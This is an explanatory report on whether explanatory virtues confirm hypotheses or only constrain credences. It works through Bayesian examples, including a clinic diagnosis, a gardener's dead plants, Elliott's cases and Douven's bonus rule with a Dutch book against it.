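# Whether explanatory virtues confirm hypotheses or only constrain credences

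## Explanation, credence and confirmation

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), whose title is an older name for IBE, describes someone who walks into the kitchen in the morning and finds a plate and a cup on the table, with breadcrumbs, butter, jam, sugar and an empty milk carton. The natural conclusion is that a housemate got up in the night for a snack and was too tired to clear the table. The evidence is also consistent with a burglar having stopped to eat, or a housemate having arranged the things to fake a snack. Either story would explain the mess, but both are contrived.

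Hardly anyone disputes that people reason like this, but there is disagreement about what the quality of the explanation contributes. Midnight snacks are far more common than burglars who stop for jam, and a person who knew only that, and never asked which story best explains the mess, would reach the same conclusion. The quality of an explanation may give a hypothesis support beyond what probability theory supplies. It may instead limit how probable a reasonable person can think each story is before seeing the table. Or it might do neither, and the probabilities already reflect everything in a good explanation that bears on truth.

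### Lovely and likely explanations

Gilbert Harman named IBE in 1965. In a passage that Cabrera quotes in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman notes that several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so the reasoner "must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before drawing the conclusion. Later writers turned this into an argument form: certain facts need explaining; hypothesis H explains them; no available competitor explains them as well; therefore H is true or, more cautiously, probably true.

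Harman thought that all non-deductive reasoning was at bottom inference to the best explanation, though few philosophers go so far. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1973) treats even plain extrapolation this way. Doctors who predict that someone will get measles have generally been right. On Harman's account, we infer that they have been right because they can tell from the symptoms, and that the same ability will explain why the doctor is right this time.

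Peter Lipton's account has drawn the most discussion. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) points out that scientists sometimes accept none of the available explanations, and sometimes accept several because they are compatible. He therefore restricts the rule to competing explanations and requires the best of them to be good enough. Philosophers still debate how good it must be.

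The "best" explanation can mean the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would provide the most understanding if true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly correct but gives very little understanding, so the explanation is likely but unlovely. A conspiracy theory that traces a hundred odd events to one hidden cause can be lovely but very unlikely. Lipton builds his account on loveliness because a rule telling scientists to infer the most probable explanation would describe what they do without explaining how they judge what is probable. He claims that they use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

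What makes an explanation lovely is a matter for lists. An explanatory virtue is a feature said to make a hypothesis a better explanation. Freedom from ad hoc assumptions, below, comes from Harman's list, and the other virtues from the lists that Cabrera collects from half a dozen later philosophers:

- Simplicity: the hypothesis posits fewer things, or needs fewer extra assumptions to yield the evidence.
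- Scope: it explains more kinds of phenomena.
- Unification: it brings apparently unrelated phenomena under one account.
- Precision: it explains the phenomena in more exact detail.
- Mechanism: it describes the parts and processes that produce the phenomena.
- Fit with background knowledge: it does not clash with what people already have reason to believe.
- Freedom from ad hoc assumptions: it contains nothing whose only job is to rescue it from the data.
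- Fruitfulness: it opens up new lines of research.

Philosophers agree more about which virtues to list than about how to use the terms for them. Paul Thagard uses "consilience" chiefly for the unifying of diverse domains, while Stathis Psillos uses it for fit with background knowledge. Lipton concedes that every analysis of simplicity or unification is controversial, and that a theory may look simple in one formulation and complex in another. Some of the listed virtues also seem to be probability under a different name. Harman's list, for example, included plausibility, and Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, cites the reply of Wesley Salmon, a critic of IBE, that plausibility is simply a hypothesis's probability before the new evidence arrives.

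Lipton saw that this sort of reply would be hard to rebut, and one of his own cases shows why. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why women in a Vienna hospital were dying of childbed fever. Almost all the cases came from one of its two maternity wards. "Epidemic influences" over the whole district could not explain that difference. The hypothesis that medical students were carrying infectious matter from autopsies could, because they examined women only in the first ward. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the fever subsided, so the same hypothesis also explained the contrast between before and after. Lipton reads this as a search for the loveliest explanation. A critic can answer that Semmelweis was looking for the factor that differs where the outcome differs, which is John Stuart Mill's method of difference and can be stated without reference to explanation.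 A critic can account for the value of precision in a similar way. An exact prediction is less probable beforehand than a vague one, so its success counts for more by the rules of probability alone.

The more convincingly Lipton shows that lovely hypotheses are the ones scientists judge probable, the easier it becomes to object that those judgments rest on something other than loveliness. Lipton replies that the match itself needs explaining. It is expected if scientists pick hypotheses for their loveliness, but looks like a coincidence if they do not. This reply uses inference to the best explanation to defend inference to the best explanation. It concerns how scientists in fact reason and leaves open whether they are right to reason that way.

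### A rare disease

Assessing whether probabilities already reflect an explanation's merits requires knowing the rules that govern them. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians make two demands on credences. First, a person's credences at any one time must obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each. Second, credences must change by conditionalization, which means that when a person learns evidence E, her new credence in hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E.

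The old credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is her credence in H and E together divided by her credence in E. Since the credence in H and E together also equals P(E | H) × P(H), Bayes' theorem follows at once:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) becomes the posterior, the credence afterwards. (Lipton's "likeliest" explanation is the one with the highest posterior, which need not be the one with the highest likelihood.) Bayes's theorem relates the credences someone holds at a single time. Conditionalization also requires her to adopt P(H | E) as her new credence in H when she learns E. People who add credence for good explanations violate this requirement rather than the theorem, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen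 considers incoherent.

Suppose that 99 in 100 patients with a long fever at a clinic have a common infection, and the other 1 in 100 has a rare disease of the small blood vessels. A new patient with a long fever also has a rash and aching joints. The rare disease causes both symptoms together in 90 per cent of cases, because the damaged vessels supply both the skin and the joints. The infection causes both together in 10 per cent of cases.

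| Illness | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common infection | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.917 |
| Rare disease | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.083 |

The two products sum to 0.108, which is P(E), and dividing each product by that sum gives the posteriors. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 feverish patients, 10 have the rare disease, and 9 of those have the rash and the aches. The other 990 have the infection, and 99 of those have the rash and the aches. So 108 patients have the same symptoms as this one, and only 9 of them, or one in twelve, have the rare disease.

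On most of the listed virtues, the rare disease is the better explanation because it gives one mechanism for two symptoms and makes both expected, but it is still eleven times less probable than the infection. People seem prone to miss this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. This matters for the argument about IBE because the likelihood of 0.90 already reflects how strongly the disease makes the symptoms expected. Anyone who holds that the disease deserves extra credence for its explanatory quality must say what that quality adds beyond the likelihood, and an opponent will answer that the extra credence counts the same merit twice.

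Explanatory merit can also enter the calculation through the prior. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines a detective investigating a woman's death from a gunshot. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective considers three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The first beats suicide on likelihood because it explains the missing note. It beats the assassin hypothesis on priors because hired killings are extremely rare. In each comparison the other factor is roughly equal, so the detective can rank the hypotheses without calculating any probabilities. But she learns only which of the three is the most probable, and the true cause of death may be something she has not thought of.

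### Raising a probability and making it high

In everyday speech, evidence that "confirms" a hypothesis more or less settles it. Philosophers also use the word for any increase in probability. In this second sense, the rash and the aches confirm the rare disease, because they raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.083. They disconfirm the infection, whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.917, though it remains far more probable than the disease. The question about explanatory virtues concerns confirmation in this second sense. A virtue could raise the probability of every hypothesis that has it and still leave most of them improbable.

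Lange gives an example from astronomy. The Sun's diameter is about 400 times the Moon's, and the Sun is on average about 400 times farther away, so the two look nearly the same size. A theory that traced the sizes and distances to a common cause would explain the match better than coincidence does, but coincidence is better supported. A defender of IBE can accept this, because on Lange's account explanatory quality is one reason for confidence among others, and other reasons can outweigh it.

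Cabrera observes that defenders of inference to the best explanation (IBE) have usually treated it as a rule for accepting hypotheses outright, while most of the recent work comparing it with Bayesian reasoning treats it as a rule about degrees of belief. Lange prefers the second reading and borrows an argument for it from Timothy McGrew. If explanatory virtues counted only when the best explanation was good enough to accept, they would count for nothing while data were scarce and then suddenly matter once enough had accumulated.

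The size of an increase in probability depends on how one measures it. If the two illnesses had been equally common at the clinic, the same symptoms would have raised the probability of the rare disease from 0.5 to 0.9. That is much more confirmation than before if measured by subtraction (0.4 against 0.073), but much less if measured by division (a factor of 1.8 against more than 8). The ratio of the two likelihoods is 9 in both cases, so by that measure the confirmation is the same. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, notes that the usual measures agree on whether evidence confirms a hypothesis but can disagree drastically about how much. A claim that simplicity lends "a great deal" of support therefore means little until somebody names the measure, though a claim that it lends some support does not depend on that choice.

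### What the axioms leave open

At the clinic, the priors came from patient records, not from the axioms. Because every patient has exactly one of the two illnesses, the axioms require the two credences to sum to 1, but they permit any division between them. A doctor who began at 0.5 for the rare disease on a whim, and then conditionalized, would end at 0.9 without violating either Bayesian demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream Bayesians regard priors as "up for grabs" so long as they obey the axioms. Likelihoods can be open in the same way when a hypothesis does not itself specify how probable it makes the evidence.

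Dellsén uses the term "subjective Bayesianism" for the view that reason demands nothing beyond the basic Bayesian rules. Objective Bayesians add further rules. Under the Principal Principle, people who know the chance of an event should match their credence to it, so a doctor who knows a clinic's rates for a disease should start from those rates rather than from a default of 0.5. Under the Principle of Indifference, rival hypotheses get equal priors when there is no reason to favour one. Some objective Bayesians want to include explanatory considerations among the extra rules.

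More evidence often makes the choice of prior matter less. If the patient at the clinic develops a second sign, independent of the first and equally strong as evidence, the probability of the rare disease rises from 0.083 to 0.45, and a third such sign raises it to 0.88. A doctor who started from a different prior would move toward the same diagnosis, because the signs have different probabilities under the two illnesses. If all the evidence is equally probable under rival hypotheses, the likelihoods cancel, and the ratio of the posteriors stays equal to the ratio of the priors however many observations are made.

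Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether theory make the same predictions, and most philosophers who prefer Einstein's do so because it does not posit an ether. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally probable will still think so after any experiment that either theory could pass. If Einstein's theory deserves more credence because it is simpler, its simplicity must either raise its prior probability, which the probability axioms allow but do not require, or give it extra probability after the evidence comes in, which conditionalization forbids.

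## What it means for a virtue to confirm, and what it means to constrain

A philosopher who says that explanatory virtues bear on rational belief might mean any of four things. Two of these are that the virtues raise a hypothesis's prior and that they add credence after the evidence comes in. The four are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same final credence.

Suppose a gardener finds in spring that the roses and the lavender in one bed have both died. She has narrowed the causes down to two hypotheses. Either the bed drained badly and stood in water all winter (H1), or it drained well, but the roses caught a mould and the lavender was exposed to frost (H2). Beforehand she had a credence of 0.5 in each, and she thinks the chance of losing both plants was 40 per cent on either. The likelihoods cancel, so conditionalization leaves her at 0.5. But H1 is simpler and traces both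 deaths to one cause, and a friend insists that her credence in it ought to be 0.6. The friend could be relying on any of these claims:

- The bonus claim: the hypothesis that best explains the evidence deserves more credence than conditionalization gives it. When a person learns E, her new credence in that hypothesis should be higher than her old P(H | E).
- The evidence claim: the fact that H would explain an observation O is itself evidence for H. If X is the proposition that H would explain O, then P(H | O and X) is higher than P(H | O).
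- The prior claim: explanatory considerations limit which priors are rational, so some credences that obey the axioms are still irrational. "Priors" here means everything a person believes to some degree before the evidence arrives, including her likelihoods.
- The fit claim: a person's credences must fit her own judgements of which explanation is better. She must not judge that H1 explains her evidence better than H2 while being no more confident in H1 than in H2.

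The evidence claim requires the gardener to learn something. Suppose she reads that standing water kills both roses and lavender, so a waterlogged bed would explain both deaths. Before reading this, she thought that, given the deaths, it was 90 per cent likely to be true if H1 is true and 60 per cent likely if H2 is. Her credence in H1 therefore rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

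| Claim | Credence in H1 before the deaths | Credence in H1 afterwards | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.5 | 0.5 | No difference |
| Bonus claim | 0.5 | 0.6 | An addition on top of conditionalization |
| Evidence claim | 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.6 | Conditionalizing on a further fact, that H1 would explain the deaths |
| Prior claim | 0.6 | 0.6 | A different starting point |
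| Fit claim | Any | Above 0.5, if she judges H1 the better explanation | Her own explanatory judgement |

Only the bonus claim conflicts with conditionalization. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* calls its supporters "ampliative" explanationists and those who accept the prior claim, such as Jonathan Weisberg, "objective Bayesian" explanationists. Both differ from "heuristic" explanationists, who use IBE to estimate P(H | E) and reach the same result as any other Bayesian. *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* distinguishes two ways of reconciling IBE with Bayesian reasoning. In the first, IBE constrains a Bayesian's probabilities. In the second, even a Bayesian who never thinks about IBE will probably adopt priors that make her likelihoods reflect the same considerations.

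Aizawa, in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, argues that scientists sometimes presuppose the evidence claim: if H explains E, that is some reason to believe H. He argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reasoned this way when they proposed that sodium ions flowing into the nerve fibre start its electrical signal. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, distinguishes this modest claim from Harman's much bolder view of non-deductive reasoning, which William Lycan called "ferocious explanationism".

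For a Bayesian, the evidence claim is partly a claim about priors, because what a person learns from X depends on the conditional credences she already has. Anyone who thinks X ought to raise everybody's credence in H is limiting which conditional credences are rational. But someone can limit rational credences without claiming that learning X should raise credence in H. If a gardener has always known that standing water kills both plants, she cannot learn X, but her friend can still object that 0.5 was the wrong starting credence. So refuting the evidence claim would not settle the wider dispute. Cabrera, in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, argues that IBE and Bayesian reasoning could be compatible even if the evidence claim were false.

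Lange thinks the prior claim concedes too much. If explanatory quality affects belief only through P(H) and P(E | H), then confirmation comes from those two probabilities and not from explanatory quality itself. He adds that this view requires treating some cases differently even though explanatory considerations contribute to confirmation in exactly the same way in each.

### Structural and substantive norms

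A structural norm requires a person's attitudes to fit together, whatever the evidence is. A substantive norm requires a person to hold the attitudes that their evidence or reasons support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, but they and someone with no political views can all see that he should not hold both. By contrast, to judge whether a person is reasonable in planning to go to medical school, one must know what information she has about her chances there and about whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

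The probability axioms look structural. Someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it will not has made a mistake, whatever the sky looks like. Conditionalization is a less clear case because it relates credences held at different times, and some philosophers think attitudes can clash only if a person holds them at once. There is also no agreed account of what all structural norms have in common. Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, counts at least 25 proposed requirements in print and argues that nobody has yet found the property that unites them. (Paul Thagard and Ted Poston have a richer kind of coherence in mind, in which beliefs support one another by explaining one another.)

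The fit claim is structural, because an outsider who knows nothing about gardens can apply it by looking only at how the gardener ranks the two explanations and how confident she is in each. The prior claim is harder to classify because it applies before any evidence comes in. But it is substantive, because applying it requires looking at what the hypotheses are about and deciding which one really is the better explanation.

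The fit claim also allows two readings, depending on the scope of "requires":

- Narrow scope: if a person judges H1 the better explanation, then rationality requires her to be more confident in H1.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if a person judges H1 the better explanation, she is more confident in H1.

On the narrow reading she can comply only by changing her credence, while on the wide reading she can also comply by giving up the judgement, since the conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The difference matters most when the judgement is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. On a narrow reading of the corresponding norm for beliefs, Ali is rationally required to believe that he can fly, but on the wide reading he can stop believing that he is Superman instead.

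Fogal and Risberg report in *Coherence and Incoherence* that the narrow reading has largely fallen out of favour, but its defenders have a serious complaint. The gardener seems to reason well if she raises her credence in H1 because she judges it the better explanation, but she seems to reason backwards if she decides that H1 must be a poor explanation only because she notices that her credence in it is low. Many defenders of the wide reading answer that separate norms govern which attitudes a person may base on which others. That answer is enough to defend the wide reading, and the fit claim below has wide scope.

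### A constraint can change the evidence

The word "constraint" suggests something weaker than confirmation, which is roughly right for the fit claim but wrong for the prior claim. Under the fit claim, a constraint does little more than keep a person's credences orderly, and the evidence largely determines what those credences are.

Suppose the gardener digs and finds sodden soil, which is three times as probable on H1 as on H2. Conditionalizing raises her credence in H1 to 0.75 if she started at 0.5, and to about 0.82 if she started at 0.6. If the prior claim is true, and explanatory considerations make any starting credence below 0.6 irrational, then 0.75 is an irrational credence on this evidence even though she updated correctly.

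Constraining the initial credence in H1, the hypothesis that one cause acted on both plants, does not change what the dead plants confirm. If the likelihoods are equal, a gardener who starts at 0.6 is still at 0.6 after finding the plants dead, so the deaths do not confirm H1. But the claim that virtues constrain credences also covers likelihoods. Suppose a rational person must think that both plants were more likely to die if one cause acted on both, say with probability 0.6 against 0.4 under the rival hypothesis. The deaths then raise the credence in H1 from 0.5 to 0.6, so they confirm H1, which they would not have done without the constraint. Someone who holds that virtues "only" constrain credences may therefore still let virtues affect what counts as evidence for what, if the constraint applies to the likelihoods and not just to the initial credence in the hypothesis.

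### Two people who get something wrong

Nora judges that waterlogging explains the dead plants better than mould and frost do, but her credence in waterlogging is 0.4 and her credence in mould and frost is 0.6. She violates the fit claim, but these facts alone don't show whether her judgement or her credences are at fault. Perhaps she has dug up the bed and found it dry and well drained, in which case she should stop thinking that waterlogging is the better explanation of what she knows. Or perhaps she has a taste for complicated stories, in which case her credences should change.

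We need more information to judge Nora's case under the other claims. Under the prior claim, we need to know which explanation is in fact better and what else she has observed. Under the evidence claim, we need to know her credence before she learned that waterlogging would explain the deaths. If it was 0.3, she has already treated that fact as evidence, and 0.4 may be the credence she ought to have. Under the bonus claim, we need to know what credence conditionalization alone would have given her.

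Victor has the opposite problem. He thinks an explanation is better the more unrelated causes it contains, so he judges mould and frost the better explanation and gives it a credence of 0.9. His credences obey the axioms, he always conditionalizes, and he satisfies the fit claim perfectly. Daoust cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's objection that people can meet every structural requirement and still be entirely wrong or unreasonable, which is exactly Victor's situation. Most epistemologists would call Victor irrational, since they hold that rational belief requires responding to evidence as well as being coherent. But criticising his preference for bad explanations as such requires something like the prior claim, because the fit claim gives him no reason to prefer simple explanations to convoluted ones.

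Victor's case also shows that the bonus claim is ambiguous. If the bonus goes to the explanation that really is best, he has been giving it to the wrong hypotheses. If it goes to the explanation that the person judges best, following the rule makes his credences worse, because he adds credence to a bad explanation each time he gets new evidence. The evidence claim is harder to criticise him with. He can accept that a hypothesis gains some support from the fact that it would explain the observations, apply this to every hypothesis alike, and still favour the convoluted ones because he started with more credence in them.

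A person who has never compared the two explanations also satisfies the fit claim, because she has no judgement for her credences to conflict with. Fogal and Risberg would not count this lack of conflict as coherence. They distinguish attitudes that support one another, attitudes that conflict and attitudes that are unrelated, such as believing that it is raining and that Washington is the US capital. They criticise most recent work for counting unrelated attitudes as coherent just because they do not conflict. So satisfying the fit claim may not be an achievement.

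*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) offers a general test of incoherence, which Nora does not clearly fail. Roughly, a person's attitudes are incoherent if there is no logically possible world in which she holds them all and they are all satisfied. A belief is satisfied if it is true. In some possible worlds, waterlogging is the better explanation but mould and frost killed the plants, just as a simple theory can be false. Nora's case looks worse if her judgement about the explanations is also a judgement about the evidence, because Fogal and Risberg list believing against one's own assessment of the evidence among the attitudes that clash. She does this if by "better explanation" she means the one her evidence favours. If she means only that waterlogging would make a more satisfying story, she has no need to change her attitudes.

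### Whether "better" already includes the prior

The same difficulty affects the usual way of stating IBE for credences, which is that people should be more confident in better explanations of their total evidence than in poorer ones. Whether this is good advice depends on whether an explanation's prior probability is part of what makes it better.

If it is not, the norm is false. The rare disease in the previous section explained the symptoms better than the infection did, but was much less probable. Appealing to "total evidence" does not fix this problem, because that evidence includes the clinic's records, and no diagnosis of this one patient explains why the infection is so common there.

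If "better" includes both the prior and the likelihood, weighted as Bayes' theorem requires, then the norm "be more confident in the better explanation" is true but empty, because it only means "be more confident in the more probable hypothesis". *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) comes close to this reading. It treats simplicity, unification, precision and other explanatory values as components of a single Bayesian calculation, so that people who weigh them all properly are doing Bayesian reasoning. That could be a good account of why people care about those values, but it gives no further guidance to someone who already has her probabilities.

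According to *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, some philosophers, including Samir Okasha and David Glass, count a high prior as part of what makes an explanation good, while Lipton and Nevin Climenhaga hold that explanatory goodness affects only likelihoods.

The norm avoids both problems if a person can judge explanations before she has settled her probabilities, and uses that judgement to settle them. For example, she might have no idea how probable waterlogging was, but notice that it needs one cause where the rival needs two, and give it a higher prior for that reason. "Better" then includes plausibility without being defined as probability. But on this reading the norm is no longer a separate rule about how confident to be given the evidence. It becomes the prior claim if her standards for judging explanations have to be good ones, or the fit claim, which Victor would satisfy, if they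 only have to be her own.

### Best if true, and most virtuous

Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, argues that the better explanation and the more virtuous hypothesis can differ, although this report has so far treated them as the same. She also argues that philosophers since Harman have used "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) for two different rules. On what she calls the subjunctive conception of IBE, people should be most confident in the hypothesis that would give the deepest understanding of their evidence if it were true. On the theoretical conception, they should be most confident in the hypothesis with the most theoretical virtues, such as plausibility, simplicity, unification and freedom from ad hoc elements.

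She argues from four pairs of hypotheses. In each pair, one hypothesis has more of a single virtue, but she argues that both would explain the evidence equally well if true.

- Plausibility: some visible stars are millions of light years away. Most people think that the universe is old enough for their light to have reached us. A creationist holds that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light used to travel much faster. The second hypothesis is wildly implausible, but if it were true, we would understand perfectly well why the stars are visible.
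- Freedom from ad hoc elements: the illusionist Uri Geller failed to show any paranormal powers on television in 1973, when a sceptic had advised on the props. Either he had no powers or he had them and was having an off night.
- Simplicity: a friend arrives without the fizzy water she was asked to buy. Either the shop had run out, or the shop had run out and she had also forgotten her wallet.
- Unification: all the boxers at a dog park have short tails. Either owners have had them all cropped, or owners have had some cropped and the others were born that way.

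In all four cases, Elliott thinks people should favour the more virtuous hypothesis, even though it would not explain any better. She thinks this is because such virtues give us reason to trust or doubt a hypothesis, and those reasons no longer matter once we suppose it true. A complicated situation has a complicated explanation, which an ideally intelligent person would understand as well as a simple one. She concludes that philosophers should keep the theoretical conception, drop the subjunctive one, and perhaps rename what is left "inference to the best theory".

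The case of the stars is convincing. How probable people find a hypothesis has no bearing on how much it would explain if true. The other cases are less secure as evidence for Elliott's preferred rule, because she stipulates that the two hypotheses are equally plausible beforehand. She also says that antecedent plausibility is just how likely a person finds a hypothesis before the new evidence, so in the case of the fizzy water the priors are equal. The likelihoods are practically equal too, since an empty shelf is enough to explain the friend's empty hands with or without her wallet. Conditionalization therefore leaves the two hypotheses level, and Elliott's verdict that the simpler one deserves more credence amounts to a bonus.

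Most readers will still share her verdict, but probably because they have not fully accepted the stipulation. People usually remember their wallets. If the friend forgets hers on one trip in ten, the simpler hypothesis is nine times as probable both before and after she arrives. Geller's case is similar. Suppose a viewer starts at 0.5 on whether he has powers, and thinks that someone with powers would have an off night one time in ten. The combined hypothesis of powers and an off night then has a prior of only 0.05, against 0.5 for no powers. After the failure, the probability that he has no powers is 0.5 divided by 0.55, or about 0.91. The viewer can reach that figure without a special rule against ad hoc hypotheses. Elliott could reply that simplicity and freedom from ad hoc elements are among the reasons the priors should be unequal. Her theoretical conception would then be a form of the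 prior claim, which is more defensible than the bonus claim.

Elliott makes a similar point about likelihoods. The philosopher Bradford Skow imagines two theories of an atom that has decayed quickly, one giving quick decay a high chance and the other a low one. He says we should believe the high-chance theory because it explains the decay better. Elliott answers that a Bayesian would favour that theory anyway. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 and the priors are equal, the posterior for the high-chance theory is 0.9, regardless of which theory would give the deeper understanding.

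Defenders of the subjunctive conception can resist Elliott's criticism most easily over unification. If waterlogging killed both the roses and the lavender, the gardener understands why each plant died and why they died in the same winter. If mould killed one and frost the other, she understands each death, but the shared timing is a coincidence. Those who consider this a real difference in understanding will deny that the two hypotheses would explain her evidence equally well. Elliott's example of the boxers' tails does not test this, because neither hypothesis leaves a comparable coincidence. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, still uses the subjunctive wording that Elliott criticises, describing scientists as evaluating theories by how well they would explain the evidence. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, separates explanation from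 the virtues as Elliott does, but concludes instead that finding explanations is a distinct goal of science, which scientists cannot replace with a search for simple or unifying hypotheses.

If Elliott is right, the prior claim needs rewording. Simplicity and unification could still limit which priors are rational, but not because simple and unified hypotheses explain better. A philosopher could then accept the whole Bayesian treatment of the virtues while denying that explanation has any part in it.

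## Adding credence for good explanations

Of the four claims, only the bonus claim requires people to break a Bayesian rule. Bas van Fraassen sketched a rule for awarding such a bonus in 1989, to attack it. Igor Douven has since made the rule precise. In a series of papers and a book, *The Art of Abduction* (2022), he argues that in some situations it serves people better than conditionalization.

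### The bonus rule

The bonus rule adds one step to the calculation for the two illnesses at the clinic. After multiplying each prior by its likelihood, a person adds a bonus to the product for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and then divides by the new, larger sum:

new credence in H = (P(H) × P(E | H) + f(H, E)) / (the same quantity summed over H and all its rivals)

Here f(H, E) is the explanatory bonus. In Douven's version, it is a fixed number c for the best explanation and 0 for every other hypothesis. Hypotheses that tie for best share c equally. If c is 0, the rule is conditionalization.

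Suppose someone tosses a coin that she thinks is equally likely to be fair or biased, with a 0.8 chance of heads if it is biased. The coin lands heads. The hypothesis that it is biased makes heads more probable and is otherwise no worse, so she counts it as the better explanation and gives it a bonus of 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Conditionalization | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
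| Biased | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.65 = 8/13 (about 0.615) | 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3 |
| Fair | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.65 = 5/13 (about 0.385) | 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 |

A difference of five percentage points builds up over repeated tosses. The bonus raises the favoured hypothesis's probability part of the way from its Bayesian posterior towards certainty, in this case by 2/15 of the remaining 5/13. That fraction depends on c and on how probable the person thought the evidence was, and it does not shrink as evidence accumulates. If she thinks each result about as likely as not, a bonus of 0.1 removes roughly a sixth of her remaining doubt about the leading hypothesis with every toss. People who follow the rule therefore become confident quickly, whether or not they are right.

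### Bets that lose whatever happens

Van Fraassen used a betting argument that he had learned from David Lewis, who presented it in a Princeton seminar in the 1970s but did not publish it until 1999. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In a dynamic Dutch book, the person makes some of the bets before she gets her evidence and some afterwards. The argument has three premises:

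1. A person's credences fix the bets she considers fair. If her credence in X is 0.6, she considers £6 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if X is true, whether she is buying or selling.
2. If she plans to update by any rule that departs from conditionalization, a bookmaker who knows her credences and her rule can offer her a series of bets, each of which she will consider fair when he offers it, that together lose her money whatever happens.
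3. It is irrational to plan to update in a way that exposes her to a sure loss.

She should therefore plan to conditionalize. Lewis proved the second premise, and the coin example shows how the bookmaker proceeds. Suppose he buys and sells tickets that pay £390 if the coin is biased, an amount chosen to keep the sums in whole pounds.

1. The conditional bet: before the toss, she sells him one of these tickets on the condition that the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she returns his money and the sale is void. Her credence in bias given heads is 8/13, so her fair price is £240.
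2. The reversal: if the coin lands heads, the bonus rule raises her credence in bias to 2/3, and she buys an identical ticket from him for £260. The two tickets cancel out, and she has lost £20.
3. The side bet: so far she loses £20 on heads and nothing on tails. To spread the loss, the bookmaker also sells her, before the toss, a ticket that pays £20 if the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is 0.65, so she pays £13.

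If the coin lands heads, she loses £20 on the first two bets and collects £20 on the side bet, so she is down the £13 she paid for the side bet. If it lands tails, the first sale is void, the reversal never happens, and she again loses £13. The bookmaker can guarantee this loss, which is 1/30 of the stake, without knowing anything about the coin that she doesn't.

### Seeing the loss coming

The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that the victim of a dynamic Dutch book can foresee the loss. She knows before the toss that she would pay £260 for a ticket she is about to sell for £240, so she can refuse to sell. Brian Skyrms replied in 1993 that the argument for conditionalization still works when the bettor can look ahead.

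The coin example shows why. If she refuses the first sale but the coin lands heads, the bookmaker can still offer her the £260 ticket. She will buy it, although by her present credences it will be worth only £240. Her credence that this will happen is 0.65, so refusing the first sale only replaces a certain loss of £13 with an expected loss of £13. If she is going to buy the later ticket anyway, the first sale is as fair as before, and she has a reason to accept it if the bookmaker offers a pound more.

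Looking ahead does help if the bookmaker makes the later offer only to people who accepted the earlier one, or if the bettor can commit in advance to not betting after the toss. But a bettor who wants to stop herself from acting on her future credences has little faith in the rule that will produce them.

Douven also questions whether losing to a bookmaker shows a fault in a person's beliefs. Skyrms holds that an ordinary Dutch book, in which a person makes all the bets at once, reveals an inconsistency, because she values the same bet differently in different forms. That diagnosis is harder to apply to bets made at different times, since someone can value a ticket at £240 before a toss and £260 after it without contradicting herself. According to the review *Igor Douven, The Art of Abduction*, Douven grants in the book that Bayesian updating avoids Dutch books and minimizes inaccuracy, but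 he treats these as only some of the virtues an updating rule can have.

### Changing the prior instead

In *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent*, Douven (1998) gives a more ambitious reply, a strategy for inferring to the best explanation "free of charge". He developed it in an article the following year. The strategy is to choose a different prior, so that conditionalizing on the evidence leads to exactly the credences that the bonus rule would have given. Since the person now conditionalizes, Lewis's bookmaker cannot offer her a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

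In the coin example, she needs a prior that gives her a credence of 2/3 in bias after heads. After tails, the fair hypothesis is the better explanation and gets the bonus, so her credence in bias must fall to 0.10/0.45, or 2/9. Some priors do both. But if she keeps her credence in heads at 0.65, the new prior makes the probability of heads about 0.85 given a biased coin and 0.44 given a fair one.

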